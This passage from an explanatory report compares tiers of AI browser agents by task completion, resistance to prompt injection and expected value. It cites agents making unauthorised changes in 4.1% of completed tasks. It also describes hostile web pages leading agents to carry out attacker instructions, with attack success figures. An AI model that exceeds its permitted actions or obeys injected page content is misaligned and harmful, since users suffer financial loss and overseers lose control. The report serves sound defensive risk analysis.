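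Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that carried out the attacker's instructions in full. The limits stopped 181 of the 248 attacks (73%) that the script could complete without them. The 7% therefore partly reflects the model failing to finish attacks that its permissions allowed. The 73% is the better measure of how much protection remains if an attacker takes over completely.

The loss in completed tasks is less certain. The drop from 68% to 58% without an attack was not statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of that size. During attacks, completion fell from 46% to 43%, which was also not significant. Some of the loss may come from the set-up, because the model was still shown functions it could not use and sometimes chose them. A commercial product would normally hide those functions from the model.

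Neither Alhindi's experiment nor Anthropic's browser tests used the same browser tasks and attacks at all four tiers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared browsers with different abilities, but those browsers also differed in model and maker. Someone may have made the full comparison across tiers elsewhere, but without it, any exact figure for how much safer the read-only tier is would be a guess.

### How many tasks each tier can do

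Usage data might show how often people need an agent to click. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a Perplexity study which found that people in knowledge-intensive occupations account for most use of Comet's agent. Occupation is a poor guide to tier, because the same analyst may want a report summarised, which a read-only assistant can do, and a travel booking changed, which takes an interactive agent. The paper also notes that there is little evidence about which environments agents can access, or whether anything limits them there.

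Task benchmarks mostly measure the general interactive tier. An early example is WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites. According to Vardanyan, the original agent completed about 59% of the tasks in 2024, and an open-source agent called Browser Use later had a reported success rate of 89.1% on 586 of them. Both agents could click and type, so neither result shows how many tasks a navigation-only agent could have finished. Vardanyan adds that such scores reveal little about reliability in daily use. Yin and colleagues' finding of a 22.9-percentage-point drop on altered sites supports this.

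The experiments with seL4 and Prismata give a rough estimate of how much usefulness limited-interaction agents lose when the limits fit each task. Agents completed about 15% fewer tasks with seL4 and about 11% fewer with Prismata. They would probably complete even fewer under a list of permitted sites and buttons written months earlier.

The share of the work that the lower tiers can do depends almost entirely on what people ask for. In the clerk's invoice job, a read-only assistant can do one of the four steps and a navigation-only agent can do two. A limited-interaction agent can do three, and most of the fourth if the clerk presses the button that sends the payment. For someone who mainly reads long reports, the read-only tier might cover nearly everything.

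A firm can measure what share of its requests each tier could handle by collecting 100 recent requests and labelling each with the lowest tier that could complete it. Suppose 55 need only the open page and a read-only assistant gets 50 of those right, for a completion rate of 50% over all the requests. An interactive agent can attempt all 100 and might complete 85. The firm should count all the requests it labels, not just those its current agent accepts. Users of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, for example, would soon stop asking for the features it turns off, so the loss would no longer appear in the records.

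### Value per task

One agent completes 50% of its tasks and another completes 85%, but the second can also do more damage, so completion rates alone don't show which is better. Assigning hypothetical prices to the completed tasks and the damage makes the comparison easier to follow.

| | Read-only assistant | General interactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 50% | 85% |
| Value of a completed task | $4 | $4 |
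| Loss from a successful attack | $200 | $20,000 |
| Loss from a mistaken change | None, since it cannot make one | $300 |

The average value of a task is then:

(share completed × $4) − (chance of a hostile page × chance the attack succeeds × attack loss) − (mistake rate × mistake loss)

In both cases below, 5% of attacks succeed. In the first, the agent encounters a hostile page in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the interactive agent makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of tasks. In the second, those rates are one in 10,000 and 0.1%.

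| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | $2.00 − $0.01 = $1.99 | $2.00 − $0.001, or about $2.00 |
| General interactive agent | $3.40 − $1.00 − $1.50 = $0.90 | $3.40 − $0.10 − $0.30 = $3.00 |

The read-only assistant is worth more than twice as much as the interactive agent in the first case, but the interactive agent is worth 50% more in the second. The tasks, tools and attack success rate are the same in both. Only the frequency of hostile pages and mistakes differs, and system cards don't report either frequency for a firm's own work.

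Better resistance to attacks would not be enough to reverse the first result. If only 0.5% of attacks succeeded, the interactive agent's value would rise to $1.80, still less than the assistant's $2.00, because mistakes alone cost $1.50 per task.

In the first case, a limited-interaction agent could be worth more than both of the others. Suppose it completes 70% of tasks and, because code restricts it to drafts and small orders, a successful attack costs $400 and a mistake costs $50. It is then worth $2.80 − $0.02 − $0.25 = $2.53. In the second case it is worth about $2.75, slightly less than the general interactive agent.

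The mistake rate deserves the most attention. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of the clear tasks they completed, far more than the 0.5% assumed here. Most such changes would cost much less than $300, so a firm should price each mistake its own test finds and use the average. It should also subtract the cost of the time people spend approving actions, which these figures leave out.

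### Good averages and ruinous losses

In the second case, the interactive agent is worth an average of $1.00 more per task than the read-only assistant. That comes to $1,000 a year for someone who gives it 1,000 tasks, but almost nobody would end up better off by that amount.

A successful attack happens in one of every 200,000 tasks. Among 10,000 users who each run 1,000 tasks a year, about 50 would lose $20,000. The other 9,950 would be about $1,100 better off than with the assistant, and the 50 would be about $18,900 worse off. The average gain is $1,000, even though one user in 200 loses far more than that.

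A company that runs the agent for all 10,000 users could set aside part of its income to repay the 50. A user with $5,000 in savings cannot spread the loss this way. Losing $20,000 could make that person miss rent or close a business, which is more than 20,000 times as bad as losing a dollar, so an average in dollars can understate the harm.

Even the company may be at risk, because many losses might occur at once. In the July test of Opus 5 without safeguards, the few attack pages that worked did so in roughly four attempts out of ten. If all 10,000 users opened one such page on the same morning, about 4,000 of them could lose $20,000 each, a total of $80 million. That could bankrupt the company even if the average loss over many years were unchanged.

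A trial period would show a firm the extra work the agent completes but is unlikely to reveal this risk. At one successful attack per 200,000 tasks, a firm that tried the agent on 1,000 tasks would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no attack succeed.

A safer method starts with the largest loss the firm or user could survive. It rules out any tier that could lose more than that in a single run, no matter how good its average value is, until someone lowers the possible loss. A spending limit, a list of saved payees or a browser profile without logins may lower it enough. The firm or user can then choose the tier with the highest average value among those that remain.
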